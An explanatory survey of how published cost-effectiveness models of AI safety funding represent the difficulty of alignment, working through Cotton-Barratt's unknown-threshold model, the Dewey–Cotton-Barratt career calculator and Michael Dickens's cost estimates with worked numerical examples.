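# How published cost-effectiveness models of AI safety represent the difficulty of alignment

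## What these models calculate and where difficulty enters

A cost-effectiveness model of AI safety estimates how much good an extra dollar or an extra researcher does by making a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence less likely. AI safety is the field that tries to prevent such catastrophes. Its central technical problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Nobody knows how much work alignment will take, so anyone estimating the value of a grant or a career in the field has to make an assumption about it, and these assumptions differ a good deal between published models.

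Most of these models come out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. They are usually written for foundations, donors and people choosing a career, though a few are written for governments. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Cost-effectiveness analysis* distinguishes cost-effectiveness analysis, which measures benefits in some outcome such as years of healthy life, from cost-benefit analysis, which measures both costs and benefits in money. Both kinds appear below because the way they represent difficulty does not depend on the unit.

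### The general formula

Nearly all the estimates have the same skeleton:

good done per dollar = (R × f × V) / C

Here R is the probability of a catastrophe if the extra work does not happen, f is the share of that risk the extra work removes, V is the value of avoiding the catastrophe, and C is the cost of the work. The catastrophe is usually existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of comparable size.

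In an invented example where the risk is 10% and a $10 million project removes one thousandth of it, the risk falls by 0.01 percentage points, to 9.99%. People in this literature call that amount a basis point of risk, and they often express cost-effectiveness as dollars per basis point, which leaves the reader to supply V.

A basis point of risk reduction is ambiguous unless the period is stated. *What does good look like for longtermism* collects several people's estimates of its price (longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions). Most of these people seem to have meant a basis point off the risk over this century, but one gave two ranges, one for the century's risk and one for the yearly risk throughout the century. When yearly risks are small, a basis point off every year's risk is worth nearly a hundred times as much as a basis point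 off the century's risk.

Other versions of the formula divide the same product differently. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, splits it into scale, solvability and neglectedness. Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve, and neglectedness reflects how little effort the problem gets now. Multiplying solvability by neglectedness gives the fraction of the problem that one more dollar solves, which is f/C.

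*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the economist Charles Jones, instead calculates the best level of safety spending, but arrives at a similar product. At that level, the ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three quantities: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one percent, the risk itself, and the value of people's remaining lives as a multiple of their consumption.

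Difficulty enters this formula through f. Modellers usually take R from forecasts or surveys of experts, V depends on ethics and on guesses about the future population, and C depends on budgets. If two funders agree on R, V and C, but one thinks a few more years of research would make AI safe and the other thinks it would take a hundred times as much, they will disagree about a grant only because they assign different values to f.

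### Required effort and the success curve

To turn "alignment is hard" into a value of f, a modeller has to define "hard". The clearest definition is in Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Future of Humanity Institute, 2014), which supposes that a problem is completely solved once total resources reach a threshold D, and not solved at all before that. For AI safety, D is the required effort, meaning the total money or research needed to make advanced AI safe.

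If D were known, planning would be easy. It is unknown, so the modeller describes it with a probability distribution. The chance of success after spending a total of x is then the probability that the threshold lies at or below x:

chance of success = P(D ≤ x)

The success curve plots this probability against x. It never falls as x grows, and it can be smooth even though the problem is all-or-nothing, because the smoothness comes from uncertainty about where the threshold lies.

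Adding a small amount of spending, Δ, to x changes the outcome only if D lies between x and x + Δ. If D is lower, the problem would have been solved anyway, and if it is higher, the extra money is not enough. For small Δ, the probability that D is in that range is Δ times the probability density of D at x. The density at x is therefore the marginal return, meaning the extra probability of success from one more unit of spending, given what others will spend.

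Suppose D is equally likely to be $10 billion, $30 billion or $100 billion, and that total spending before advanced AI arrives will be $20 billion. The chance of success is one third, because $20 billion covers only the lowest value. Adding $5 billion would not change that chance, since none of the values lies between $20 billion and $25 billion. Adding $10 billion instead would bring the total to $30 billion and raise the chance to two thirds.

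Real beliefs are less concentrated on a few values, so we can spread each third of the probability evenly over a range that ends at the old value: $0 to $10 billion, $10 billion to $30 billion, and $30 billion to $100 billion. The success curve still passes through the same three points, but without jumps. The marginal return is about 3.3 percentage points per billion dollars in the first range, 1.7 in the second and 0.5 in the third. At $20 billion, the chance of success is now 50%, and one more billion raises it by 1.7 points. The remaining risk is also 50%, so that billion removes about 3.3% of it, which is the value of f.

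If the easiest third of the probability in this example moves into the middle range, the chance of success at $20 billion falls from 50% to 33%, but the marginal return doubles to 3.3 percentage points per billion. If that third moves into the top range instead, the chance of success falls to 17% and the marginal return stays at 1.7 points. So the claim that alignment is harder than people think doesn't by itself imply that extra work is more or less valuable. The value of extra work depends on how much probability lies just above the amount that will be spent anyway.

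R and f are not really independent. In a threshold model, both come from the distribution of D, so new evidence about difficulty should generally change both. A modeller who takes R from a survey and guesses f separately has to keep them consistent by hand.

Cotton-Barratt calls the all-or-nothing threshold a simplification, since resources are not all alike and researchers may be lucky or unlucky, but he expects that allowing for this would not change the results much. He designed the method for one-off problems with few close precedents, and lists research questions as the main example in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (2014). Safety work may instead reduce risk gradually, but this matters less than it seems for an expected-value calculation. 80,000 Hours, for example, gives a 10% chance of solving an entire problem the same score as a certain 10% reduction in it. A success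 curve can also start above zero, if AI might turn out safe with no special effort, or level off below one, if no amount of spending could remove some of the risk. Treating D as one fixed amount may be a more doubtful simplification, because the effort required could grow as AI systems become more capable.

### Marginal and average return

The average return is the total probability of success divided by the total effort. It is easier to estimate than the marginal return, but it doesn't measure what additional effort would add. In the smoothed example, $50 billion of total spending gives a 76% chance of success, an average of 1.5 percentage points per billion. The next billion adds only 0.5 points, so a donor who judged a grant by the average would overestimate its effect threefold.

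In *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* (2022), Jordan Taylor originally used the average impact per researcher to estimate the impact of one more. He assumed a 10% chance that the alignment research community would avert a disaster in the scenarios where its work mattered, and divided this by the expected number of people in the field. The first commenter objected that the chance of averting disaster with 500 researchers seems much more than half the chance with 1,000, so the second 500 add less than the first. Taylor agreed and added a correction that makes each further researcher contribute less than the one before, at a rate set by the user's answer to a question about halving the size of the field.

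Averages are still common. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) assumes in its middle case a 50% chance that the whole field cuts the risk by 5%, then divides the benefit equally among 2,500 researchers.

The correction can also raise an estimate. Marginal impact is below average impact when returns diminish and above it when they increase (Effective Altruism Concepts, *Thinking at the margin*). Another commenter on Taylor's estimate thought increasing returns quite possible in AI safety, because one brilliant researcher might get nowhere alone while a whole organisation might succeed. Returns increase where a success curve is still getting steeper, and the models differ on whether the field is at such a point.

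### Counterfactual impact

R is the risk without the extra work, so its value depends heavily on what would happen otherwise. The counterfactual impact of an action is the difference between what happens if someone takes it and what would have happened if they had not. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt notes that if one funder does not pay for a piece of research, it usually happens later, so the benefit of funding it is the value of having the answer sooner. He contrasts this with breaking a cipher to read a single message. AI safety seems closer to the cipher case in one respect, because it has a deadline after which a solution is useless, namely the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

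The effect of new money also depends on how other funders react. It may attract them by showing that an area is worthwhile, or lead them to put their money elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt assumes, as a first approximation, that their spending does not change. For a person choosing a job, the equivalent worry is replaceability. If someone equally good would otherwise have taken the post, little of the work done in it counts as the impact of the person who did take it. Taylor thinks this matters less in AI safety than in most fields, because the field has so much room to grow.

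No experiment can settle these questions. Global health researchers can compare villages that received a treatment with villages that did not, but as *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* points out, nobody can try different strategies on several copies of the world. Values of f for existential risk therefore rest heavily on judgement, even when the calculations that use them are complex.

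### Monte Carlo models

Single best guesses can mislead when every input is uncertain, so a Monte Carlo model uses a probability distribution for each input instead. A computer draws one value at random from each distribution, calculates a result, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of results as well as an average.

The three-value example can be worked out by hand. Let D be $10 billion, $30 billion or $100 billion as before, and let total spending be either $20 billion or $50 billion, with equal probability. There are six equally likely combinations, and spending reaches D in three of them. An extra $10 billion turns failure into success in only one of the six, where spending was $20 billion and D is $30 billion. In a larger model, too, the average benefit of safety work comes from the minority of runs in which the work turned failure into success.

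Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a model to compare the cost-effectiveness of work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. By default, the model in *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* (2023) takes 150,000 draws from distributions that the user can change. Certain critical events, such as a project failing or backfiring, also happen at random within each run, so the output shows how often the effort achieves nothing or does harm.

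Rethink Priorities acknowledges weaknesses in the method. Users have to choose a distribution even for quantities they know almost nothing about, and the choice can be fairly arbitrary. The model also draws each input independently. This is especially awkward for AI safety because a high baseline risk and a hard alignment problem tend to go together, but independent draws will often pair a high risk with an easy problem.

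### The ways of representing difficulty

Michael Dickens, who writes about where to donate, later applied Cotton-Barratt's idea of a threshold to the cost of solving alignment. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses an S-shaped curve to work out when funders should spend their money ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work). Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, apply standard cost-benefit analysis to government spending on catastrophic risks. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, commissioned models of programmes that train or recruit researchers.

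| Treatment of difficulty | What the modeller assumes | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown threshold | A probability distribution for D; AI is safe once total effort reaches D | Cotton-Barratt; Michael Dickens |
| S-shaped curve | The chance of success rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off as preparedness grows | Cook and Corlouer |
| Exponential decline to a floor | Each extra dollar removes the same share of whatever removable risk is left; some risk always remains | Jones |
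| Directly assumed risk reduction | A project changes the yearly risk by a proportion that the user enters | Rethink Priorities |
| Fixed price per unit of risk | A given sum buys a given reduction in the probability of catastrophe | Shulman and Thornley |
| Measurement stops at research output | Programmes produce research years, adjusted for quality, with no conversion into risk | Center for AI Safety |

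The first three treatments supply a whole success curve, so readers can find the marginal return at any level of spending. A directly assumed reduction or a fixed price gives the marginal return at only one point. That may be enough for judging a single grant this year, but it doesn't show how the return would change once spending has doubled. The Center for AI Safety's modellers left out the marginal return, on the grounds that translating research into a change in risk would take strong assumptions.

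## Owen Cotton-Barratt's model of a problem of unknown difficulty

A threshold model needs a probability distribution for D, the required effort, but there is no record of solved alignment problems to base one on. In his 2014 model, Cotton-Barratt tries to derive a usable distribution from ignorance about the difficulty. He had in mind problems like building an economical fusion reactor, settling the Goldbach conjecture (an old question about prime numbers) or specifying human values concretely, where people can't estimate the work required even to the nearest factor of ten. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but people can estimate its cost fairly well.

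Splitting a problem of this kind into parts doesn't help much. One part may contain nearly all the difficulty, so researchers learn little about how much work remains by finishing the others.

### From ignorance to a flat distribution

Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this degree of ignorance is that there is no amount X for which we would put more than 30% probability on D lying between X and 10X. Our beliefs then cover at least three or four powers of ten. If we plot them on a logarithmic scale, the curve should be fairly smooth, because great uncertainty blurs the details, and it should probably have one peak, unless we have several distinct ideas about how someone might solve the problem. Any short stretch of such a smooth, wide curve is close to flat, so he treats it as flat.

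A log-uniform distribution is flat on a logarithmic scale, so it gives every doubling of D the same probability. The threshold is as likely to lie between $1 billion and $2 billion as between $10 billion and $20 billion, although the second interval is ten times as long. The curve can't be flat everywhere, because the probabilities would then add up to more than one. The modeller therefore picks a lower limit x, where a solution first becomes plausible, and an upper limit y, by which the problem would surely be solved. The curve between these limits forms a box on the graph. To pass the 30% test, y must be more than 2,000 times x.

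The box is crude, and Cotton-Barratt admits that it fits the curve in his illustration rather badly. Over the central range, though, it is never wrong by much more than a factor of two, which is a small error compared with the uncertainty in most estimates of this kind.

### The chance of success and the marginal return

On the logarithmic scale the box has width w = ln y − ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. Its area must be 1, so its height is 1/w. The chance that total spending of z is enough equals the share of the box to the left of z:

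chance of success by z = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

The marginal return is the slope of this curve. Since the slope of ln z is 1/z, we get:

marginal return at z = 1 / (z × w)

As an invented example, let x be $10 million and y be $100 billion (Michael Dickens later chose an actual dollar range for D). The box covers four powers of ten, and w is about 9.2. Spending $1 billion covers two of the four, so it gives a 50% chance of success. Each doubling of the total adds 7.5 percentage points, whatever the starting total. This is called logarithmic returns, and it implies that an extra dollar does a tenth as much good when the total is ten times as large.

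Difficulty has a surprisingly weak effect on the marginal return. Raising the upper limit on the cost of alignment from $100 billion to $10 trillion lowers the chance of success at $1 billion from 50% to 33%, but it raises w only from 9.2 to 13.8, which reduces the marginal return by a third. This hundredfold change matters much less than a tenfold change in what everyone else will spend.

These formulas describe beliefs before any work has begun. If people have spent z and would have recognised a solution had they found one, they have learned that D is above z. The modeller cuts off the part of the box to the left of z and stretches the rest upwards until its area is 1 again. The new width is ln y − ln z, and the marginal return becomes larger:

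marginal return after spending z without success = 1 / (z × (ln y − ln z))

In the example, spending $1 billion without success removes half of the box, so the return doubles. The figures below show how many percentage points an extra $10 million adds to the probability of success.

| Total spending | Return as judged before any work | Return after spending the total without success |
|---|---|---|
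| $1 billion | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| $10 billion | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| $50 billion | 0.0022 | 0.029 |
| $90 billion | 0.0012 | 0.11 |

The last row looks odd because an extra $10 million appears more useful after $90 billion of failure than after $10 billion. This result comes from assuming that $100 billion is enough to solve the problem, which means a solution must be close as spending approaches that figure. The return starts to rise once spending passes about 37% of the upper limit, y. Few people would reason this way about a real research field, so the third formula is only safe to use when spending is well below y.

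The formula also overstates the chance of immediate success when a solution is still far off. For example, it gives another $100 spent on fusion today a real chance of producing a working reactor today. Cotton-Barratt answers that a funder should care about the money's counterfactual effect, including its effect on when the solution eventually comes, and that a short period when success is clearly out of reach changes this effect much less.

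### The Pareto version

Cotton-Barratt began from a more extreme kind of ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a problem should have beliefs that look the same whatever unit they use, and this forces them to follow a power law. After they have spent z without success, their beliefs about D form a Pareto distribution, which has a long upper tail. The chance that D is greater than some larger amount s is then (z/s)^α, where the shape parameter α sets how fast large values become improbable. The marginal return is:

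marginal return after spending z without success = α / z

Both versions multiply 1/z by a factor, and only that factor differs. In the example, the Pareto distribution matches the box after $1 billion has been spent without success if α is about 0.22. The two then give the same chance of success for the next dollar, but the difference between them gradually grows with further spending. If total spending doubles, the box gives a 15% chance of success and the Pareto distribution 14%. If it rises a hundredfold, the box gives certainty and the Pareto distribution 63%.

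He prefers the box for practical reasons, since people can more easily say how much would surely be enough than judge a shape parameter by introspection. He also points out that a Pareto distribution always leaves a real chance of success in the next minute, although we may be confident that no solution is that close.

A commenter on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* wasn't convinced by the choice of a Pareto distribution and asked whether the difficulty of any set of solved problems had ever followed one. Cotton-Barratt replied that he wasn't really defending the choice, and referred to Fallenstein and Mennen, who had proposed the distribution for the difficulty of building general-purpose AI and had given fuller reasons. This is a weak point because he could see no way to work out α from first principles and had hoped to estimate it from a broad class of solved problems, and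 without such data it is a guess.

### Known limits and impossible problems

The flat approximation fails when we know something definite about how much work is needed. Suppose a project combines a research problem of unknown difficulty with a routine task that will certainly take 1,000 units of work. D can't be below 1,000, and if the research might be easy, a lot of the probability lies just above that figure. The chance of success then stays at zero for the first 1,000 units and rises steeply over the next few. Returns might be roughly logarithmic again only far above 1,000.

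Or suppose we know a slow, repetitive method that would take 100,000 units, but don't know whether a quicker one exists. Returns may be logarithmic while researchers look for the quicker method, but there is a spike of probability at 100,000 units, where the slow method would solve the problem. The plain box therefore doesn't fit the beliefs of an alignment researcher who thinks there is a safe but very expensive fallback.

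Both the box and the Pareto distribution also assume that the problem has a solution. One commenter illustrated this by asking how long Cotton-Barratt expected to practise before getting a Harry Potter levitation spell to work. Cotton-Barratt suggested using the model to estimate the chance of success if a solution exists, then multiplying by the probability that one does. In principle, failure should lower that probability over time, but he thought a decision-maker could use today's best estimate.

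The correction matters most when spending nears the box's upper limit. If we start out 80% confident that alignment can be solved for $100 billion or less, spending $90 billion without success should reduce our confidence to about 4%. This lowers the return on the next $10 million from 0.11 to 0.005 percentage points and removes the upturn in returns near the limit.

### From research in general to AI safety

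In December 2014 Cotton-Barratt used the model to derive a formula for the benefit per dollar of research, which gave a mathematical meaning to the "tractability" factor that 80,000 Hours and others had been scoring by judgement. A simple version runs:

benefit per dollar = (p × B) / (R × ln(y/z))

B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is current yearly spending and z is total spending so far. y is now the total spending at which the chance of success reaches p, so it no longer has to guarantee success. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt guessed a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, spending of $5 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches a hundred times its current level, which gives $22 of benefit per dollar.

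This version is hard to apply to AI safety. It counts the benefit of research as getting a solution sooner, whereas alignment has a deadline, and the benefit of solving alignment is hard to express in the same units as cheap electricity. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, avoided the second problem by comparing AI safety work aimed at scenarios where roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work aimed at scenarios where it arrives in 20 to 70 years.

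Because of the deadline, z in the formula has to be everything that people will have spent by the time AI arrives, not just what they have spent so far. That total is smaller if AI comes early, so an extra year of work is worth more in early scenarios than in late ones. This may compensate for early scenarios being less likely.

### Early AI against late AI

The first of the report's two models assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work others do later. The value of a little extra work on either problem is the probability p of facing that problem, times the chance that the extra work solves it. With logarithmic returns, this chance is proportional to n/r, where r is the total work the problem will receive and n is the relevance of work done today. The ratio of the two values is:

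value of early work / value of late work = (p early / p late) × (n early / n late) × (r late / r early)

Cotton-Barratt includes the relevance term to account for what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that researchers have a better idea of what will be useful for AI systems built soon than for those built decades from now.

Work done now may also attract more people to the field, so the second model goes to the other extreme and assumes that all work on each problem grows exponentially from the work already done. If somebody raises the total so far by 1%, it stays 1% higher for good. Under logarithmic returns a 1% increase adds the same chance of success whatever the total is, so the date of the deadline drops out. One unit of work is a larger percentage of a small field than of a large one, which leaves:

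value of early work / value of late work = (p early / p late) × (h late / h early)

Here h is the work people have done on each problem so far. Cotton-Barratt got the ratios by asking researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group where he worked. Eight gave a probability ratio after discussing it, and he collected five estimates of each of the other ratios without discussion.

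| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, late to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, late to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, so early work is about three times as valuable as late work for its direct effect. The second gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so late work is about 1.5 times as valuable as early work through the growth of the field. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that neither is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other, and that people working on the late problem should mainly try to bring others into the field. He also tentatively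 suggested that the field should pay more attention to early AI.

The respondents' estimates varied widely around these medians. In the first model, combining the lowest estimate of each ratio makes late work eight times as valuable as early work, while combining the highest makes early work about 150 times as valuable as late work. These combinations may not match any one respondent's estimates, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

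Forecasters also now put much more weight on early AI than these researchers did in 2015, which raises the first ratio. If early and late AI were equally likely and the other medians were unchanged, early work would be 15 times as valuable directly and three times as valuable through growth, so the two models would no longer disagree about which work is more valuable. The growth model favors early work once early AI is more than a third as likely as late AI.

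Cotton-Barratt left a term for each problem's difficulty out of the simple models because it rarely matters much, but the report includes it in an appendix. The term depends on how many orders of magnitude the difficulty, D, might span. Even if that range is six orders of magnitude for one problem and only three for the other, the terms differ by a factor of two, so difficulty has little effect on the comparison. He warns that the assumption of logarithmic returns was "doing quite a bit of work", and anyone who rejects it could reach quite different results.

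When r is uncertain, the formula needs the average of 1/r, which is not the same as 1 divided by the average of r. If total work by the deadline is equally likely to be 1,000 or 10,000 researcher-years, the average of r is 5,500, but the average of 1/r is the same as for a known total of about 1,800. Extra work is therefore worth about three times as much as the average of r implies, because most of its value comes from the scenario where others do little work.

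The next step was to find better parameters. The Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* lists a recommended grant of $119,670 to Cotton-Barratt for follow-up work. The project abstract, also published by the institute, describes a plan to estimate nearsightedness from how well people had anticipated earlier challenges, and to ask experts for the quantities that couldn't be estimated from history.

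### The career calculator

In August 2015 Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, another researcher on AI risk, put an interactive calculator online for people who were thinking of joining the field. It estimates the probability that one more safety researcher averts an existential catastrophe, and it asks the user for three quantities:

- the total existential risk from developing highly capable AI, given all the safety work that others will do
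- the size of the safety research community by the time such AI arrives
- the share of the bad outcomes that doubling this community would avert

Take a risk of 10%, a community of 10,000 and a tenth of the bad outcomes averted. Doubling the community then lowers the risk by one percentage point. Spread equally over the 10,000 extra people, that is one in a million each, but with logarithmic returns the first newcomers contribute more than the last. The marginal return at the start of a doubling is the average over the doubling divided by ln 2, which is 0.69:

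(0.10 × 0.10) / (10,000 × 0.69) = about 1.4 in a million

The ten-thousandth newcomer would add about half as much, 0.7 in a million.

Dewey and Cotton-Barratt suggested comparing the result with one in 10 billion. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they seem to have a lot of influence over the future, so a career with much less than a one in 10 billion chance of averting catastrophe is probably a poor use of one person's share of that influence. The result in the example is 14,000 times that threshold. Dewey and Cotton-Barratt expected the method to be right to within a few orders of magnitude, so the estimate could be far too high and still exceed the threshold.

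A donor can divide the result by the cost of a researcher, as a commenter explained in *Quant model for AI safety donations*. At the commenter's round figure of $1 million per researcher, the example gives a risk reduction of 1.4 in a trillion per dollar, or about $70 million per basis point.

### What the doubling question hides

Most people find it easier to guess the effect of doubling the effort than to draw a distribution for D, but the guess implies a view about D. In the box model, each doubling removes an equal share of the bad outcomes. A guess of one tenth therefore implies that ten doublings, or 1,024 times the original effort, would remove them all. A guess of one percent implies that this would take a hundred doublings, which is more effort than the world could ever supply.

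A person who gives the low answer probably thinks instead that research can't prevent most of the bad outcomes at any price, perhaps because developers would ignore the results. The answer combines both beliefs in one number. If research could avert only half of the bad outcomes, and five doublings were enough to do so, the answer would again be a tenth. The distinction doesn't matter to one person choosing a career, but a funder who hopes to expand the field a hundredfold would want to know that progress stops after five doublings.

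"A tenth per doubling" can also mean a tenth of the remaining risk, which is the Pareto version with α of about 0.15. One extra researcher then has nearly the same effect, 1.5 in a million, but ten doublings leave 35% of the risk instead of none.

One user of the calculator objected that early work is worth the most per person and that the size of the field near the end may not tell us much, since adding people can't always make work go faster. Cotton-Barratt guessed that this changed the answer by less than a factor of ten, because a field that is larger at the end was probably larger along the way. The calculator also leaves out early researchers' influence on which questions the field pursues. Another user found the inputs as puzzling as the original question, and Cotton-Barratt's only defence was that he found it substantially easier to get a sense of their plausible range.

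Later estimates still measure effort in doublings but make new guesses about the effect of each one. In the discussion of Taylor's career estimate, a commenter proposed spreading the chance of success over successive doublings of the field's cumulative effort, and mentioned a 5–10% relative reduction in risk for each doubling. Another commenter thought returns might well increase, and doubted that anyone could write down a concrete formula for what talent produces.

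*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a calculator by a first-year university student, takes its default of 5% per doubling from the first commenter's suggestion. Its author is least confident about this input and says nobody has measured it. They also say it almost entirely determines whether the whole field, about 1,100 people, lowers the risk by 0.03 or by 3 percentage points. Under the default settings, a safety career is worth as much as giving $5.1 million a year to the global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. At 3% per doubling, the equivalent is $1 million a year. These totals deserve little weight because the default risk of catastrophe, 0.75%, came from a sourcing error. The forecasting group it was attributed to actually estimated 25% in 2022, and the author now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions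 imply.

A commenter there thought the biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does harm, for example by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. The author considered assigning a 90% chance that a doubling lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, for an average reduction of 8%. Cotton-Barratt's model cannot represent this possibility because its success curve never falls.

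### The Oxford Prioritisation Project

In 2017 a group of volunteers in Oxford spent five months deciding where to give £10,000, and gave it to 80,000 Hours. One of the organisations they modelled was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does technical research on alignment. Sittler and Jacob L, in *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*, call the group's four quantitative models its main intellectual contribution but also "extremely speculative". They say the team developed the models in the last few weeks, after much of the team had stopped taking part.

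The MIRI model may have used the same form as the career calculator, but the evidence is indirect. Cotton-Barratt helped the project for a few hours. The commenter who explained how to convert the calculator's output into a figure per dollar also reported that the project valued a MIRI researcher's whole career at $1.8 million, drawn from a distribution between $1 million and $3 million. The conversion requires such a value, and using this one would raise the price of a basis point in the example above to about $125 million. But any model that counted researchers would need a cost per researcher, so this doesn't establish that the project assumed logarithmic returns.

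A reader commenting on *Four quantitative models, aggregation, and final decision* understood that the team had started with a strong prior belief that no organisation can do enormous amounts of good. The estimate for MIRI was so uncertain that it barely shifted that belief, and MIRI did not rank first.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Impact is measured in powers of ten above a typical charity, and the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a model puts one charity at 4 with a standard deviation of 4, its adjusted estimate is only 0.24. A charity at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 gets 0.8 and ranks higher, although its unadjusted estimate was a thousand times lower. The reader found this implausible because the argument for working on existential risk is that the stakes are out of the ordinary, and a prior drawn from ordinary charities nearly cancels it.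 With such a prior, the width of the distribution for D can determine which charity gets funded, even though it has only a mild effect on the marginal return in Cotton-Barratt's model.

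## Michael Dickens's models of the cost of solving alignment

Cotton-Barratt's model requires a range for D, and Michael Dickens has proposed one in dollars, estimating that solving alignment will cost between $1 billion and $1 trillion. Dickens (2026), *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*, uses this range to compare donations to two kinds of work. He defines general alignment work as getting a superintelligent AI to pursue any goal at all without killing everyone, and alignment-to-animals as making an aligned AI good for animals. A 2021 model of his also treats D as an unknown threshold, but is about how quickly donors should spend.

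### The distribution and the 12% chance of success

Dickens puts a 75% probability on alignment costing about $32 billion to $1 trillion to solve, and 25% on it costing $1 billion to $32 billion. The two ranges are equal halves on a logarithmic scale. A subsidiary model estimates total investment in alignment, and that estimate gives a 12% chance of success.

His write-up doesn't state the investment figure, but we can work back to it if we assume that each half of the range is log-uniform and that investment is a single number. The lower half spans 1.5 powers of ten, so for a total of x billion dollars between 1 and 32:

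chance of success = 0.25 × log₁₀(x) / 1.5

A 12% chance then corresponds to about $5.2 billion. Doubling that amount adds 5 percentage points to the chance. Each doubling above $32 billion adds 15 points, because the probability is three times as dense there.

| Total investment | Chance of success | Marginal return (percentage points per extra $1 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $5.2 billion | 12% | 1.4 |
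| $10 billion | 17% | 0.72 |
| $20 billion | 22% | 0.36 |
| $40 billion | 30% | 0.54 |
| $100 billion | 50% | 0.22 |
| $500 billion | 85% | 0.04 |

The marginal return goes up between $20 billion and $40 billion because of the jump in density at $32 billion. A smoother curve would probably have a gentler bump there, or none.

If investment is uncertain, the 12% alone does not determine the marginal return. Equal chances of $1.7 billion and $16 billion also give 12%, but the marginal return is then 2.4 percentage points per billion dollars instead of 1.4.

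For scale, estimates in the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of grantmakers, add up to roughly $550 million of giving in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. At the 2026 rate, donors alone would spend $5.2 billion in about three years. Ten years at that rate would come to $18 billion, which gives a 21% chance of success on this curve. The comparison is loose because some of this money goes to things other than alignment research, and the figures leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

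Dickens says that 12% matches his intuition, but he would go a bit higher, maybe to 20%, which on this curve takes about $16 billion. Budgets are only one reason for his pessimism. In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, Dickens (2026) complains that work on AI capabilities gets over 100 times as much investment as safety, and that companies plan to have AI solve alignment for them. In the comments, he guessed an 80% chance of human extinction if someone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques.

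### The comparison with work for animals

Alignment-to-animals work helps only if somebody solves general alignment, since otherwise nobody can give the AI any chosen goal, and if the resulting AI would not have been good for animals anyway. The work is probably cheaper than general alignment, and early spending may draw other people into a field that has received almost no funding so far. Dickens gives general alignment no such field-building bonus because it is already well known.

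| Input | Default |
|---|---|
| Chance of solving general alignment | 12% |
| How many times cheaper alignment-to-animals is | 3 to 30 |
| Field-building multiplier for alignment-to-animals | 1 to 10 |
| Chance that an aligned AI is good for animals by default | 70% |
| Badness of the bad outcome for animals, relative to the goodness of the good one | 0.01 to 0.1 |

Dickens chose all of these values himself, mostly by intuition. After allowing for the two conditions, he finds that a dollar makes 1.7 times as much progress on alignment-to-animals as on general alignment, with a 90% interval from 0.22 to 5.1.

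A short calculation comes very close to this result:

relative progress per dollar = cost factor × field-building multiplier × chance of solving alignment × chance that aligned AI is bad for animals

If the two wide ranges are 90% intervals of log-normal distributions (the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve), their averages are about 12 and 4, and the average of the product is 12 × 4 × 0.12 × 0.3, or about 1.7. The median of the product is only about 1.1, so alignment-to-animals comes out ahead in just over half of the draws, and a minority of very favourable draws raises the average.

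Progress on one problem may be worth more than progress on the other, so Dickens also compares the two by their effect on animals alone. General alignment helps animals too, because in the model an aligned AI has a 70% chance of being good for them. On this measure, alignment-to-animals is 2.7 times as good as general alignment, with an interval from 0.34 to 7.9. If he fixes the field-building multiplier at 1, general alignment is instead 1.5 times as good. He calls the choice a close call, which matched his guess from before he built the model, and admits that he may have subconsciously picked inputs to fit that guess.

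He considers the last input in the table the most uncertain, and says one could reasonably set it to 100 or more if a bad future would be full of suffering wild animals. But the ratio stops being meaningful at a much lower value. The model counts misaligned AI as neutral for animals, so with a 70% chance of a good outcome and a 30% chance of a bad one, general alignment has no expected benefit for animals when the bad outcome is 2.3 times as bad as the good one is good, and causes expected harm above that.

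### Why the cost of alignment cancels

Dickens says the cost of solving alignment "doesn't affect the output at all". This follows from his rule that the value of marginal spending is inversely proportional to the cost of solving the problem. If alignment costs D dollars, a dollar covers 1/D of it. If alignment-to-animals costs a tenth as much, a dollar covers 10/D of it. The ratio between these shares is ten whether D is $1 billion or $1 trillion, so people who disagree about the difficulty of alignment can still agree on the comparison.

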